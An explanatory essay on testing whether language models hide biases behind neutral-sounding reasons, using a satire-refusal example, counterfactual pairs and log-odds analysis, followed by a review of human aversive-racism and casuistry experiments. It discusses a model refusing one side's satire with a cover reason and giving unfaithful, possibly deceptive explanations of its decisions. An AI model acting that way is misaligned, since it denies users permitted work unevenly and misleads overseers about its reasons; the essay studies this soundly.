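# Detecting model biases that hide behind plausible neutral justifications

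## What does it mean for a bias to hide behind a neutral reason?

A bias hides behind a neutral reason when an attribute such as race, sex or political party influences a decision that an acceptable reason could also explain. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people for decades. In one form, called aversive racism, people sincerely reject prejudice but discriminate when something other than race can explain their choice. Large language models also make decisions and give reasons for them, so they could show the same pattern.

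Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a satirical news story about a politician, and the model declines, saying the story "could mislead readers". Another user sends the same request but names the politician's rival, and the model writes the satire. Each response is easy to defend by itself, since invented news stories do fool people and political satire is an old and respectable genre. A reviewer who saw only the refusal would probably attribute it to caution. But the stated reason doesn't explain why the model treated the two requests differently, because a satire of the rival could mislead readers just as well.

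The rules that developers write for their models leave room for both responses. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, counts it a mistake to refuse a reasonable request by citing possible but highly unlikely harms, and also a mistake to help someone make defamatory claims about real people. A satire can fall under either heading, depending on who reads it and how. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts a refusal as political bias only when the model declines a political query without a valid justification under the company's own rules. That is a sensible way to grade one response, but a grader who assesses responses one at a time and accepts "could mislead readers" as valid will clear the refusal without looking at the rival's satire.

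A *cover reason* is an acceptable, neutral reason that could also excuse a biased decision. A *stated reason* is any reason a person or model gives for a decision, whether or not it caused the decision. In the satire case, "could mislead readers" is both, and it may or may not have caused the decision.

### How a model comes to refuse, and to explain itself

A large language model is a program that produces text using patterns learned from a huge number of examples, rather than rules programmers wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build one in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising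 undesirable ones. Much of a model's tendency to refuse requests comes from post-training.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) says that OpenAI traditionally trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. With GPT-5, it moved to training that rewards as much help as safety allows. OpenAI's shorter post on the same work, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could be for a holiday show, a school project or a bomb. The newer approach gives a model more ways to treat two people differently, because it can help both but give one a less detailed answer.

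A written principle also leaves plenty of room for trained behaviour to vary. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has rewarded in training, including one that begins, "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views". This sentence names no party, but applying it requires a judgement about what counts as "unduly", and the wording does not guarantee that the model learned the same threshold for everyone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges more generally that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in situations that training did not cover.

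Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* can look like an accurate record of how the model reached its decision even when it leaves out factors that mattered. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as *faithful* if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. An explanation that cites only the worry about misled readers is therefore unfaithful if the politician's party also influenced the decision, even if the worry was a real factor too. Researchers use the term *unverbalized bias* for a factor that shifts a model's decisions but that its written reasoning does not cite as a reason.

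Researchers cannot read the true causes of a model's decision directly from its internal numbers, and *RFEval* (2026) notes that the field has no consensus definition of faithfulness, so they mostly judge faithfulness from behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The explanation in the satire case fails that test, because anyone who believed it would have wrongly predicted a second refusal.

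From here on, a *refusal* is a response that declines all or part of the request. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sort refusals by the reason given: none, a lack of ability, the developer's policy, or something wrong with the request. "Could mislead readers" belongs to the last group. Li and colleagues judge whether a response is a refusal by what it delivers, because a model sometimes says it is refusing and then does the task anyway. Refusals without a reason will remain fairly common, since Askell and colleagues allow Claude to withhold its reasons as long as it is open about not helping.

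A *hedge* is a response that withholds a judgment or weakens it with caveats without openly refusing. If the model had written the first satire too, but under three paragraphs of warnings about misinformation, it would have hedged on one side only. Researchers classify hedges differently. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) treats compliance with a disclaimer as a partial refusal. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* scores compliance and hedging separately, so a response can comply fully and still hedge so heavily that a reader can hardly find a position in it. The same pair of responses can therefore show a gap in refusals under the first scheme but not the second.

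### Bias without a verdict

*Bias* here means a systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute of the input, and the term does not imply that the shift is wrong. International standards bodies define it similarly, as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" (quoted in Smith, 2023, *Operationalising AI bias standards*). The law firm Michalsons quotes the same standards report as saying that a system may need some bias to do its job, and that the concern is unwanted bias.

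A chatbot that answers more cautiously when a user gives their age as twelve is biased by age in this sense, but few people would object. The politicians are a harder case. If forgers had spent the past month circulating fake stories about one of them, extra caution about that name might be right, even though the name itself shifts the decision. Whether a shift exists is an empirical question that can be answered without deciding whether the shift is unfair. Unfairness depends on arguments about politics and ethics that counting refusals can't settle, and Anthropic admits that political bias has no agreed definition.

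### Four causes that look the same from outside

Suppose the model does decline satire of one side more often. At least four different things could be going on.

The concealment could be deliberate, meaning that the party drove the decision and the model gave another reason in order to mislead. Askell and colleagues define deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person has not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. Because deception requires an attempt, the charge is serious and hard to prove. Something in the model would have to represent the real reason and produce a different one in its place.

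The model could also produce the explanation afterwards, with no awareness of what caused the decision. The party changes the decision, and the model then generates the sort of sentence that usually accompanies a refusal. Barez and colleagues give both ulterior motives and after-the-fact rationalisation as cases in which logically correct steps have nothing to do with what led to the conclusion. The stated reason doesn't cause the decision in either case, but only an ulterior motive involves an intent to hide. Askell and colleagues leave open whether Claude's reports about itself are accurate about what happens inside it, so a wrong explanation may be an innocent error.

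A rule applied unevenly is also different, because the stated reason is a real cause of the model's behavior. The model does respond to the risk of misleading readers, but it refuses at a lower level of risk for one politician than for the other. Perhaps its training examples of harmful fabrication featured one party more often. Its explanation is true but omits the difference in threshold. A developer would fix this by correcting the threshold, and training the model to be more honest might not help.

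Finally, the difference could be noise, and the user who got a refusal might have got the satire by asking again. Models usually pick their words partly at random, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they can produce inconsistent outputs from identical inputs. Switching off the random choice reduces this inconsistency but does not eliminate it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) attributes the remaining flips between refusing and complying to tiny differences in how the hardware does arithmetic and to mistakes by the model that graded the responses.

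### Counting pairs

Of the four, noise is the easiest to deal with, because repetition exposes it. The basic tool is the *counterfactual pair*, two inputs that are the same except for one attribute, here the politician's side. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reasons that if changing only that attribute flips the decision, the tester can attribute the flip to it and check whether the explanation mentions it. If the model sometimes changes its decision even when the input stays the same, the test needs many pairs.

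In a hypothetical test of 100 pairs of requests, each pair with its own satirical premise, the model declines 30 of the requests about side A and 18 about side B, a gap of 12 percentage points. It declines both requests in 10 pairs, neither in 62, only the one about A in 20, and only the one about B in 8. The whole gap comes from the 28 *discordant pairs*, where the decisions differ: (20 − 8) / 100 = 12 points. If the side made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. A fair coin tossed 28 times gives a split of 20 to 8, or a more lopsided one, about 3.6% of the time, so chance is a poor but possible explanation for the gap.

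### Two signatures of a hidden bias

A gap of 12 points shows that the side matters, but not that a bias is hiding behind a neutral reason. To detect hiding, a test can measure whether the gap grows when the model has a neutral reason available that could justify it.

Suppose the test has two versions. In one, users ask for a limerick that nobody could mistake for news, so there is little reason to worry about misleading readers. In the other, they ask for a mock news report, where that worry is reasonable and applies equally to both politicians. This is a simple *matched-justification design*, in which the same cover reason fits both members of a pair and the experimenter varies whether it is available. Say the model declines 10% of limericks about side A and 8% of those about side B, but 40% and 20% of the mock reports. The gap is 2 points without the cover reason and 20 points with it.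 The 18-point difference between the two gaps is an *interaction*, meaning that the gap changes with a second condition.

Percentages can show an interaction even when the bias is constant, though, because differences between rates tend to be small near 0% or 100%. Another model declines 2% of the limericks for side A and 1% for side B, but 50% and 33% of the mock reports, so its gap grows from 1 point to 17. The usual remedy is to convert each rate *p* into *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which does not compress differences near 0% or 100%. For the limericks, the log-odds are ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89 and ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60, about 0.70 apart. For the mock reports, they are ln(0.50/0.50) = 0 and ln(0.33/0.67) = −0.71, about 0.71 apart. On this scale, the bias against side A is about the same for both formats. The percentage gap grew because mock reports made refusals more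 common for both sides. The model with the 18-point interaction still shows an interaction on this scale, since its gap in log-odds rises from 0.25 to 0.98.

The right scale depends on the purpose. Percentages measure the effect on users, here 17 extra refusals in every hundred requests. But the claim that a cover reason leads the model to show a bias it otherwise suppresses is much stronger if the gap also grows in log-odds.

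The other sign is in the stated reason. Sometimes the model gives the reason on only one side, as in the satire case, where it cited the reason to refuse one request and didn't mention it in response to the matching one. Sometimes removing the reason makes no difference. Suppose the user adds that the mock report will carry the word "satire" on every line and will go to one friend who is in on the joke. If the model was refusing because readers might be misled, most of the refusals should disappear. If it declines side A as often as before, perhaps with a new reason, the original reason probably had no effect on the decision. It may still have had one, because the model could have had two reasons that were each enough for it to refuse. The experimenter also has to be sure that the change really removed the worry, since the friend could forward the report and someone could crop the label out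 of a screenshot.

The two signatures can conflict. Removing the neutral reason should shrink the gap if the bias depends on that reason for cover, but should leave the gap unchanged if the reason has no effect on the decision. A single model is unlikely to show both patterns on the same task, so researchers should say in advance which one they expect. An unevenly applied rule complicates matters further, because it also produces a gap that appears when the rule applies and disappears when it doesn't. Refusal rates alone may not distinguish such a rule from a bias that depends on cover.

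## Do people discriminate more when an acceptable excuse is at hand?

Experiments suggest that people do, although the samples are mostly small and some results point the other way. In 1979, the psychologists Snyder, Kleck, Strenta and Mentzer asked people to choose between two booths where they could watch a film. Someone was already sitting in each booth, and one of these two people was in a wheelchair. For some participants, both booths showed the same film. For others, the films were different, so anyone who didn't want to sit with the wheelchair user could explain the choice as a preference for the other film.

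Cunningham and de Quidt (2016), in *Implicit Preferences Inferred from Choice*, report that 18 of 24 participants (75%) sat with the wheelchair user when both booths showed the same film, but only 8 of 24 (33%) did when the films were different. Liking a film is an equally good reason to enter either booth, so this is a matched-justification design.

### Why the researchers swapped the films

One participant's choice in this experiment can't show whether they were avoiding the wheelchair user, because they may simply have wanted to see the other film. Snyder and colleagues therefore varied which film played in which booth, a method called counterbalancing. Suppose that 70% of people prefer film 1 and that nobody cares who sits next to them. Then 70% will choose the wheelchair user's booth when it shows film 1, and 30% will choose it when it shows film 2. With equal numbers of participants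 in each arrangement, the average is 50%, however popular film 1 is. An average well below 50% therefore suggests that the neighbour affected people's choices.

The observed 33% is below half, but with only 24 people, that could be chance. A fair coin tossed 24 times comes up heads eight times or fewer about 7.6% of the time. The drop from 75% to 33% is harder to attribute to chance, and Snyder and colleagues relied on it to conclude that people had used a film preference as an excuse to avoid the wheelchair user.

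Cunningham and de Quidt object that this comparison is not a proper test, because strong tastes in films can also change the percentages. Suppose three-quarters of people slightly prefer to sit with the wheelchair user but care much more about the film, while the remaining quarter avoid the wheelchair user whatever is showing. When the films are the same, 75% sit with the wheelchair user. When the films differ, the three-quarters follow their taste in films and sit with the wheelchair user half the time. That is 37.5% of all participants, or 9 out of 24, and the experiment found 8. The percentage falls even though nobody in this imaginary group needs an excuse or changes their mind about whom they would like to sit with.

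Cunningham and de Quidt show that a mixture of people with consistent preferences could produce exactly the observed figures if some people's choice of neighbour depends on which film is playing. If nobody's choice depends on the film, the figures go slightly beyond what consistent preferences allow, but the excess is probably not statistically significant. A better experiment would record each person's choices both with and without the excuse. *Implicit Preferences* (Cunningham and de Quidt, 2022) gives a formal theory of what such choices can reveal.

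### Aversive racism

Psychologists have mostly studied this pattern in connection with race. Dovidio, Pearson and colleagues (2008) describe aversive racists as people who consciously endorse equality but have unconscious negative feelings toward Black people. The theory is about white Americans who would be sincerely upset to learn that they had discriminated, not people who knowingly hold racist views and hide them.

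In *Implicit Attitudes and Discrimination against People with Physical Disabilities*, Dovidio, Pagotto and Hebl predict that aversive racists will treat Black people well when unequal treatment would obviously be about race, and will discriminate when they have an excuse such as doubts about a candidate's qualifications. The excuse protects their opinion of themselves as well as their reputation, so the theory predicts discrimination even when nobody is watching.

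This combines a claim about behaviour with a claim about its cause. The gap between groups could well grow when an excuse is available even if people know they are discriminating. An experiment that only counts decisions can support the first claim, but it can't show that the feelings behind the decisions are unconscious.

### The hiring experiment

The best-known test is by Dovidio and Gaertner (2000), in *Aversive Racism and Selection Decisions*. They asked 194 white students whether they would recommend a job candidate, who was either Black or white and had strong, weak or ambiguous qualifications. Each of the six combinations had a group of 30 to 34 students. Each student judged only one candidate, so nobody could directly compare a Black candidate with a white one.

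| Qualifications | Black candidate recommended | White candidate recommended | White advantage, percentage points | White advantage, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91% | 85% | −6 | −0.58 |
| Ambiguous | 45% | 76% | 31 | 1.35 |
| Weak | 13% | 6% | −7 | −0.85 |

White candidates had a large advantage when the qualifications were ambiguous and a small disadvantage when they were clear. An employer who turned down a Black candidate with ambiguous qualifications could have pointed to real shortcomings in the application. The white candidate's application had the same shortcomings, but about three-quarters of the students recommended that candidate.

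Recommendation rates near 0% and 100% could have hidden bias in the clear cases, which we can check using log-odds. If students had held the same log-odds bias of 1.35 against strong Black candidates, then given the 85% rate for strong white candidates, about 59% of students (19 of 32) would have recommended the strong Black candidate. In fact, 91% (about 29) did. For weak candidates, the same calculation gives a rate of less than 2% for the Black candidate, but the actual rate was 13%.

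A constant bias of that size therefore doesn't fit. But the size is uncertain, because it comes from two groups of about 32 students each. The 95% confidence interval for the 31-point gap runs from roughly 8 to 54 points, or about 0.3 to 2.4 in log-odds. A constant bias at the bottom of that range would predict that 26 out of 32 students (81%) recommend the strong Black candidate, which isn't far from the 29 who did. The result for weak candidates depends on even fewer people, since 13% and 6% are about four students and two.

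A direct test of whether the bias changed also suggests that it was larger in the ambiguous case. If every group had 32 students, the difference between the ambiguous gap and the average gap in the two clear conditions is about 2.1 in log-odds, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 1% of the time. If only the strong candidates are used for comparison, the figure is about 4%. These calculations are rough because there were so few students, and they don't establish how much larger the bias was.

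Dovidio and Gaertner found the same pattern in two waves of data, collected in 1988–1989 and 1998–1999. Students in the later wave reported less prejudice than those in the earlier one, but both groups discriminated when qualifications were ambiguous and not when they were clear. This is some evidence that the pattern was not due to chance, although the same researchers ran both waves and each had only part of an already small sample.

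### Emergencies and requests for help

Excuses are hard to study in hiring decisions, because an ambiguous application also gives the employer less information. Emergencies avoid this problem. Dovidio, Pagotto and Hebl describe an experiment that Gaertner and Dovidio published in 1977, in which white bystanders encountered a Black or white victim. Bystanders who believed they were the only witness helped Black and white victims alike. Those who believed that other people had also witnessed the emergency helped Black victims much less often than white ones.

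The presence of other witnesses is a good cover reason because people really do assume that someone else will step in. It also applies equally to both victims and gives the bystander no information about either of them. The objection about limited room for bias still applies, though, if nearly everyone helps when they are the only witness.

In 2005, Saucier, Miller and Doucet combined the results of about 40 years of studies on white people's willingness to help. As Dovidio, Pagotto and Hebl report, white people helped Black people less than they helped other white people when the situation offered more non-racial reasons for not helping. This agrees with the bystander experiment and draws on many more participants. But the studies were not randomly assigned to these conditions, and they differ in other ways. For instance, situations that offer more excuses may also be more dangerous or tiring.

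Research on disability is less consistent. Taylor (1998), in *Factors Affecting Behavior Toward People With Disabilities*, had people, some in wheelchairs, ask shoppers for a small sum of money, either with or without a reason. A request without a reason is easy to turn down, so a hidden reluctance to help disabled people should have appeared in those cases. Instead, shoppers helped wheelchair users more often than people who could walk, whether or not the request included a reason.

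*The Effects of Effort on Helping the Physically Disabled* reports a similar result. Participants helped a disabled and a non-disabled person about equally when helping was easy, but helped the disabled person significantly more when it took a lot of effort. Effort is a good excuse for not helping, so if participants had wanted to avoid the disabled person, they should have helped that person less when helping was hard. But the comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the disabled person needed the help more, depending completely on others to finish the task.

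### Suppression and justification

Crandall and Eshleman proposed a more general account in 2003, the justification-suppression model. It starts from what they call genuine prejudice, a negative feeling about a group that people usually can't observe directly in themselves. People suppress this feeling because others would disapprove or because they want to be fair. A justification lets them express some of it without guilt or blame. Other people see only the prejudice that remains after both processes.

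On this account, aversive racism is one case of a pattern that can occur with any group. The film in Snyder's experiment, the weak point in an application and the other witnesses to an emergency all serve as justifications. The account also covers people who know they dislike a group, since those who fear being found out have a reason to wait for an excuse.

If an excuse lets people act on prejudice they would otherwise suppress, it should have a large effect mainly on people who are prejudiced but strongly motivated not to show it, and mainly when social norms protect the group in question. People who dislike a group and see nothing wrong with saying so will discriminate with or without an excuse, and people who don't dislike the group won't discriminate in either case. A simple comparison of group averages would miss this difference between people.

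Genuine prejudice can't be measured directly, so if an experiment finds no effect of an excuse, a defender of the model can suggest that the participants weren't prejudiced, that they suppressed their prejudice too well, or that the excuse wasn't good enough. The model is more useful when researchers first measure people's motivation to control prejudice and predict who will respond to the excuse.

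### How well has the pattern held up?

Dovidio, Pagotto and Hebl see considerable evidence for the theory of aversive racism and extend it to disability. They cite a 1999 experiment by Colella and Varma in which participants did not rate disabled people lower when objective measures of job performance were available. The same participants did discriminate when predicting future performance and recommending training, where no record could contradict them.

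Their other main example is a 2007 experiment by Louvet. Management students rated job applicants with or without a wheelchair for a sales job with a lot of public contact or an accounting job with very little. The students showed bias against wheelchair users only for the sales job, and rated them lower on competence but not on agreeableness. Dovidio, Pagotto and Hebl take this as students using the public's presumed prejudice as an excuse to discriminate. That may be right, but the excuse isn't neutral between the applicants. A student who expects customers to react badly to a wheelchair has a reason, however unfair, to reject only the applicant who uses one, whereas a taste in films could justify choosing either booth.

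Ambiguous decisions don't always lead to discrimination against the minority group, and in some studies people favoured that group. Dovidio, Pagotto and Hebl cite a 1992 meta-analysis by Mullen and Dovidio, in which people rated the achievements of disabled people more highly than comparable achievements by people without disabilities. Axt, Ebersole and Nosek reported in 2016 that people choosing applicants for an academic honour society set a lower bar for Black applicants than for white ones. Aversive racism would have predicted a higher bar, because it is easy to find an excuse for rejecting someone when applicants have fairly similar records. Some participants may have been trying to compensate for prejudice, or may have assumed that a Black applicant had overcome more to get the same grades.

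Field studies of hiring also vary. The research-methods blog Data Colada compared a famous experiment with a later one, both of which sent employers made-up résumés and got responses to about 8.2% of them. White applicants were 3 percentage points more likely to get a response in the famous experiment and 0.4 points less likely in the later one. The later result was not significantly different from zero, and Data Colada concluded that the new data ruled out any effect large enough for the original study to have detected. The racial gap can therefore be large in one study and absent in the next. Neither experiment tested excuses directly, because neither varied how easily an employer could justify a rejection. An experiment that did would have to detect a change in the racial gap, which usually takes many more participants than detecting the gap itself.

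Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026) report a large test of the claim about unconscious feelings in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*. The study was an adversarial collaboration, meaning that researchers who disagree with each other designed and ran it together. They gave 2,114 white Americans several laboratory tasks that measure discrimination, along with direct and indirect measures of racial attitudes. The direct measures were questions about people's attitudes, while the indirect measures were meant to detect more automatic reactions without asking.

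People's reports of their own attitudes explained about 45% of the variation in discrimination, and the indirect measures explained about 2.5% beyond that. This counts somewhat against the theory that people sincerely deny the feelings that drive their behaviour, because those who discriminated most tended to have reported less favourable attitudes. It doesn't rule the theory out, since the indirect measures did add some explanatory power and the behavioural tasks were not very reliable. Axt and colleagues also found some evidence that the indirect measures predicted behaviour better among people less motivated to control prejudice, as the idea of suppression would suggest. But the study did not vary whether people had an excuse, so people may still discriminate more when they have one, even if unconscious feelings contribute little to this.

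### Other explanations

A growing gap in ambiguous cases doesn't have to involve excuses at all. When an employer knows little about a candidate, beliefs about the candidate's group can fill in what is missing. Suppose an employer scores candidates out of 100 and believes, rightly or wrongly, that white candidates average 60 and Black candidates 50. The employer's estimate for any one person is a weighted average of the application and the group:

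estimate = *w* × (score suggested by the application) + (1 − *w*) × (group average)

The weight *w* is closer to 1 when the application is more informative. If a white candidate and a Black candidate both submit detailed applications that suggest a score of 70, and *w* is 0.95, their estimates are 69.5 and 69.0. If the applications are vague and *w* is 0.5, the estimates are 65 and 60. An employer who hires anyone above 62 would hire both candidates in the detailed case, but only the white one in the vague case. This is still a bias, and may well be unfair or illegal, but the employer isn't hiding anything and, except perhaps in court, would have no trouble giving the real reason.

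Whether this explains Dovidio and Gaertner's result depends on why the ambiguous candidates were hard to judge. Their applications may have contained little information, or they may have clearly described someone of middling ability. Stereotypes should matter more when information is missing. If all three applications were equally informative, the employer would give the stereotype the same weight each time, and the difference between the estimates for Black and white candidates would stay the same. Such a constant bias fits the recommendation rates poorly.

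Discrimination may also come from favouritism toward one's own group. *With malice toward none (2014)* gives the example of a manager who gives an employee the benefit of the doubt about her work because they have a personal connection through the manager's daughter. Another employee, Robert, has no such connection and gets a rating of "meets expectations", a smaller raise and no promotion, although the manager has nothing against him. Shared race or religion could influence a judgement in the same way.

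Dovidio and Gaertner's figures could reflect generosity to white candidates rather than harshness to Black ones. Students recommended the ambiguous white candidate 76% of the time, not far below the 85% for the strong one. A control group that judged the same application without learning the candidate's race would have helped to separate the two explanations. The result is the same for a rejected Black candidate either way, but someone looking for hostility toward Black candidates could miss favoritism toward white ones.

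Katz offered a different explanation in 1981. People often feel both sympathy and aversion toward members of a stigmatised group, and Katz proposed that this conflict makes their reactions more extreme in both directions. In experiments that Dovidio, Pagotto and Hebl describe, Katz, Glass, Lucido and Farber had participants respond to someone's mistakes with bursts of very unpleasant noise. Participants who could make amends by copying out sentences for a handwriting study copied about three times as many for a wheelchair user as for someone who didn't use a wheelchair. In a version with no chance to make amends, participants gave the wheelchair user the harshest ratings.

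Mixed feelings could explain why people sometimes favour a stigmatised group when no excuse is available, as when 75% of participants chose to sit with the wheelchair user. This explanation fits the hiring experiment less well. If mixed feelings made reactions to Black candidates more extreme in both directions, students should have been especially hard on the weak Black candidate. But they recommended that candidate slightly more often than the weak white one, although this is weak evidence because it rests on about four recommendations against two.

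The bystander experiment is the hardest of these to explain through stereotypes about ability, because extra witnesses don't make a victim harder to assess. Favouritism could still play a part, since bystanders might be more willing to help someone of their own race even when they have an excuse not to. That would be a bias that appears when a neutral reason is available, even though it involves no hostility toward the person who isn't helped.

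## How do people fit their reasons to a biased choice?

People can fit their reasons to a choice by changing how much weight they give each reason. In the film and bystander experiments, the situation provided the excuse. But many decisions involve several respectable criteria that favor different options, and someone who already prefers one candidate can give more weight to whatever that candidate does best. Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick call this *biased weighting* in *Implicit Bias and Anti-Discrimination Policy*.

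Suppose an employer scores two candidates out of 10. One gets 8 for education and 5 for experience, and the other gets 5 for education and 8 for experience. The employer combines the scores with a weight *w*:

total = *w* × education + (1 − *w*) × experience

If *w* is 0.55, the more educated candidate wins by 6.65 to 6.35. If *w* is 0.45, that candidate loses by the same margin. Either weight is reasonable. The employer is biased only if the weight depends on who the candidates are, for instance if it is 0.55 when a man has the better education and 0.45 when a woman does. When one candidate is better on both criteria, no weight between 0 and 1 changes the winner. This may partly explain why Dovidio and Gaertner found discrimination only when qualifications were ambiguous.

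### Swapping the credentials

Researchers can test whether an employer chose a man over a woman for his experience or because he was a man by swapping the two candidates' credentials, much as Snyder and colleagues swapped the films. Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) did this in studies of hiring and college admissions in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*. They use *casuistry* to mean finding more acceptable criteria to justify a biased decision.

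*Implicit Bias in the Courtroom* (Kang et al., 2012) gives the figures for one of these studies. Participants played the manager of a construction company who had to fill a senior job. Two of the five candidates stood out, one with more education and the other with more experience. Some participants saw only the candidates' initials, which hid their gender. For others, the more educated candidate had a man's name and the more experienced one a woman's, or the other way round. Participants ranked the candidates and then wrote what had mattered most in their decision.

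| What participants saw | Chose the more educated candidate | Ranked education above experience |
|---|---|---|
| Initials only | 76% | 48% |
| Man has more education | 75% | 50% |
| Woman has more education | 43% | 22% |

If participants had cared only about credentials, each column would show roughly the same percentage in all three rows. The man would have won about 76% of the time when he had more education and about 24% when he had less, an average of 50%. In fact, he won 75% of the time with more education and up to 57% with less. (The second figure is a maximum because some participants may have chosen one of the three weaker candidates.)

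Apart from sampling error, the percentages also imply that at least 32 in every 100 participants would have chosen the educated candidate with a man's name but not with a woman's. Since 57 in every 100 passed over the educated woman, more than half of those 57 would have chosen a man with the same file. Nobody can tell which ones, because the rest would have passed over the man too.

But the bias appeared in only one of the two arrangements. A general preference for men should also have helped the educated man, but he did no better than the same file did with initials. Perhaps the participants who preferred experience felt strongly about it. The names may also have changed what the credentials meant. Someone might assume that a woman with less time on building sites would struggle to lead a crew, but not worry about a man with the same record. That person would be relying on a stereotype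 while sincerely giving "experience" as the reason.

### What participants said mattered

The stated reasons changed along with the choices. When the woman had more education, 22% of participants ranked education above experience, compared with 50% when the man had more. Among participants who saw only initials, the figure was 48%, and an unbiased group would have stayed near that level.

Some summaries overstate this result. Gawronski and colleagues write that participants listed education as the most significant criterion when the man had more education, and experience when he had more experience. Payne and Cameron (2015) give a similar account in *Divided Minds, Divided Morals*. But even when the man had more education, only half of the participants ranked education above experience.

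In the group that saw only initials, 76% chose the more educated candidate but only 48% ranked education above experience, so at least 28% chose a candidate whose main advantage they did not rank higher. People's written reasons therefore matched their choices only loosely, even when sex could play no part. The evidence of bias is that the reasons changed when the names did, since a mismatch between someone's reason and their choice is not evidence of bias by itself.

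In American courts, lawyers can use peremptory challenges to dismiss some potential jurors without giving a reason. The Supreme Court ruled in *Batson v. Kentucky* in 1986 that lawyers can't do this because of a juror's race, and courts now commonly ask for a justification when a challenge looks suspicious. Gawronski and colleagues cite experiments, published by Sommers and Norton in 2007, in which race influenced the challenges that advanced law students and practising lawyers made, but their justifications were entirely race-neutral. A judge who hears one such justification has no matching case with a juror of another race to compare it with.

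### Whose weights shift, and in whose favour?

Norton and colleagues' hiring study had no condition in which the two leading candidates were equally qualified, so it can't show whether bias grows when an excuse is available. *Processes in Racial Discrimination* (Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner, 2002) came closer to testing both this and how people weight qualifications. White students evaluated Black or white university applicants whose school grades and test scores were both strong, both weak, or one strong and one weak. The researchers also measured the students' self-reported prejudice.

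The more prejudiced students discriminated against Black applicants, compared with the less prejudiced students, only when grades and test scores conflicted. In those cases, they weighted the grades and scores in ways that could justify rejecting Black applicants. Unbiased students would have given grades the same weight whether or not a Black applicant had good ones.

This fits the justification-suppression model, which predicts that an excuse will mainly affect people who have some prejudice to suppress. It fits less well with the idea that people who sincerely reject prejudice are the ones who need an excuse, since the students who discriminated had reported more prejudice. But the researchers could not assign prejudice at random, and students who score high on a prejudice questionnaire may differ from others in many ways, including their views on affirmative action.

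People can use the same method to favour a minority group. In *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006), participants choosing between Black and white candidates in hypothetical college admissions favoured the Black candidates but gave nonracial reasons. Their level of prejudice predicted both whom they chose and how they justified it. Kang and colleagues add that these were Princeton undergraduates, who changed how much weight they gave grades relative to the number of advanced classes. So the pattern doesn't depend on hostility to a disadvantaged group. Participants may well have thought it was fair to favour the Black candidate and still preferred to cite grades.

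### Redefining the job of police chief

*Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) looked for the same shift when people assessed only one candidate. In the first experiment, 73 people each evaluated an applicant for police chief, who was a man or a woman and either well educated or streetwise. They also rated how important various qualities were for the job on an 11-point scale. Kang and colleagues incorrectly describe participants as seeing two finalists.

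Participants rated the importance of education at 8.27 when the male applicant had it and 7.07 when he didn't. They did not raise its importance in this way when the female applicant had it. They even rated being family oriented and having children as more important when the man had those attributes (6.21 against 5.08), although the difference was only borderline significant.

Even an unbiased group might rate education higher after reading about a well-educated applicant, because education may be on their minds. But this effect should be the same for a man and a woman, so the evidence of bias is that the rating rose more for the man.

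The 73 people were split into four groups of only about 18 each. The 95% confidence interval for the difference of 1.2 points runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.0, so the shift could be small or very large. The shift appeared for education but not for street skills. If people redefine the job to suit a man, a streetwise man should have made street skills seem more important. Everyone may already have thought a police chief needed street skills, which would have left little room for the rating to rise. The education result may also have been partly luck, since a chance difference is more likely when several criteria are measured.

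The second experiment used the job of women's studies professor, for which stereotypes favour women, and found bias against a male applicant. Simple hostility to women can't explain both results. They make more sense if people start with an idea of who suits the job, perhaps from a stereotype, and then decide that the job requires what that person offers.

### Do people know they are doing it?

Uhlmann and Cohen found that the participants who felt most objective were also the most biased. This doesn't show that they were unaware of the influence of sex, though Gawronski and colleagues take it as a sign that people shift the weights without being aware of it. Someone who has adjusted the criteria can check that the decision follows from them, which would feel like objectivity. But a person who openly believes that men make better police chiefs would also feel objective while favouring a man.

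According to Payne and Cameron, later studies found that people who had made a decision through casuistry remembered the criteria they had used less accurately. This is some evidence that they hadn't carefully planned a cover story, since they would have had good reason to remember one. It doesn't prove that they were deceiving themselves, because people can also forget a deliberate excuse.

Norton, Sommers and colleagues tried to remove people's need to excuse a biased choice. Their participants read two sample college applications with the same total score on the SAT, a standard admissions test. One applicant had a 4.0 grade average and had taken six Advanced Placement (college-level) classes in school. The other had a 3.6 average and had taken nine. Participants then ranked eight admissions criteria by importance, without choosing an applicant or expecting to justify a choice.

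When the Black applicant had the higher grades, 77% of participants ranked grades above advanced classes, compared with 63% when the white applicant had them. If race had no influence, the two figures should have been about equal. Participants had not yet made a decision, so they were not rationalising one after the fact. Kang and colleagues point out that participants could still have deliberately picked criteria that would help one group.

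This result also suggests that a stated reason may be true even when the choice is biased. If race alters how much weight someone gives to grades before they choose, they may be right to say "the grades decided it", but the grades would have counted for less if the other applicant had earned them. This resembles the unevenly applied rule in the satire example.

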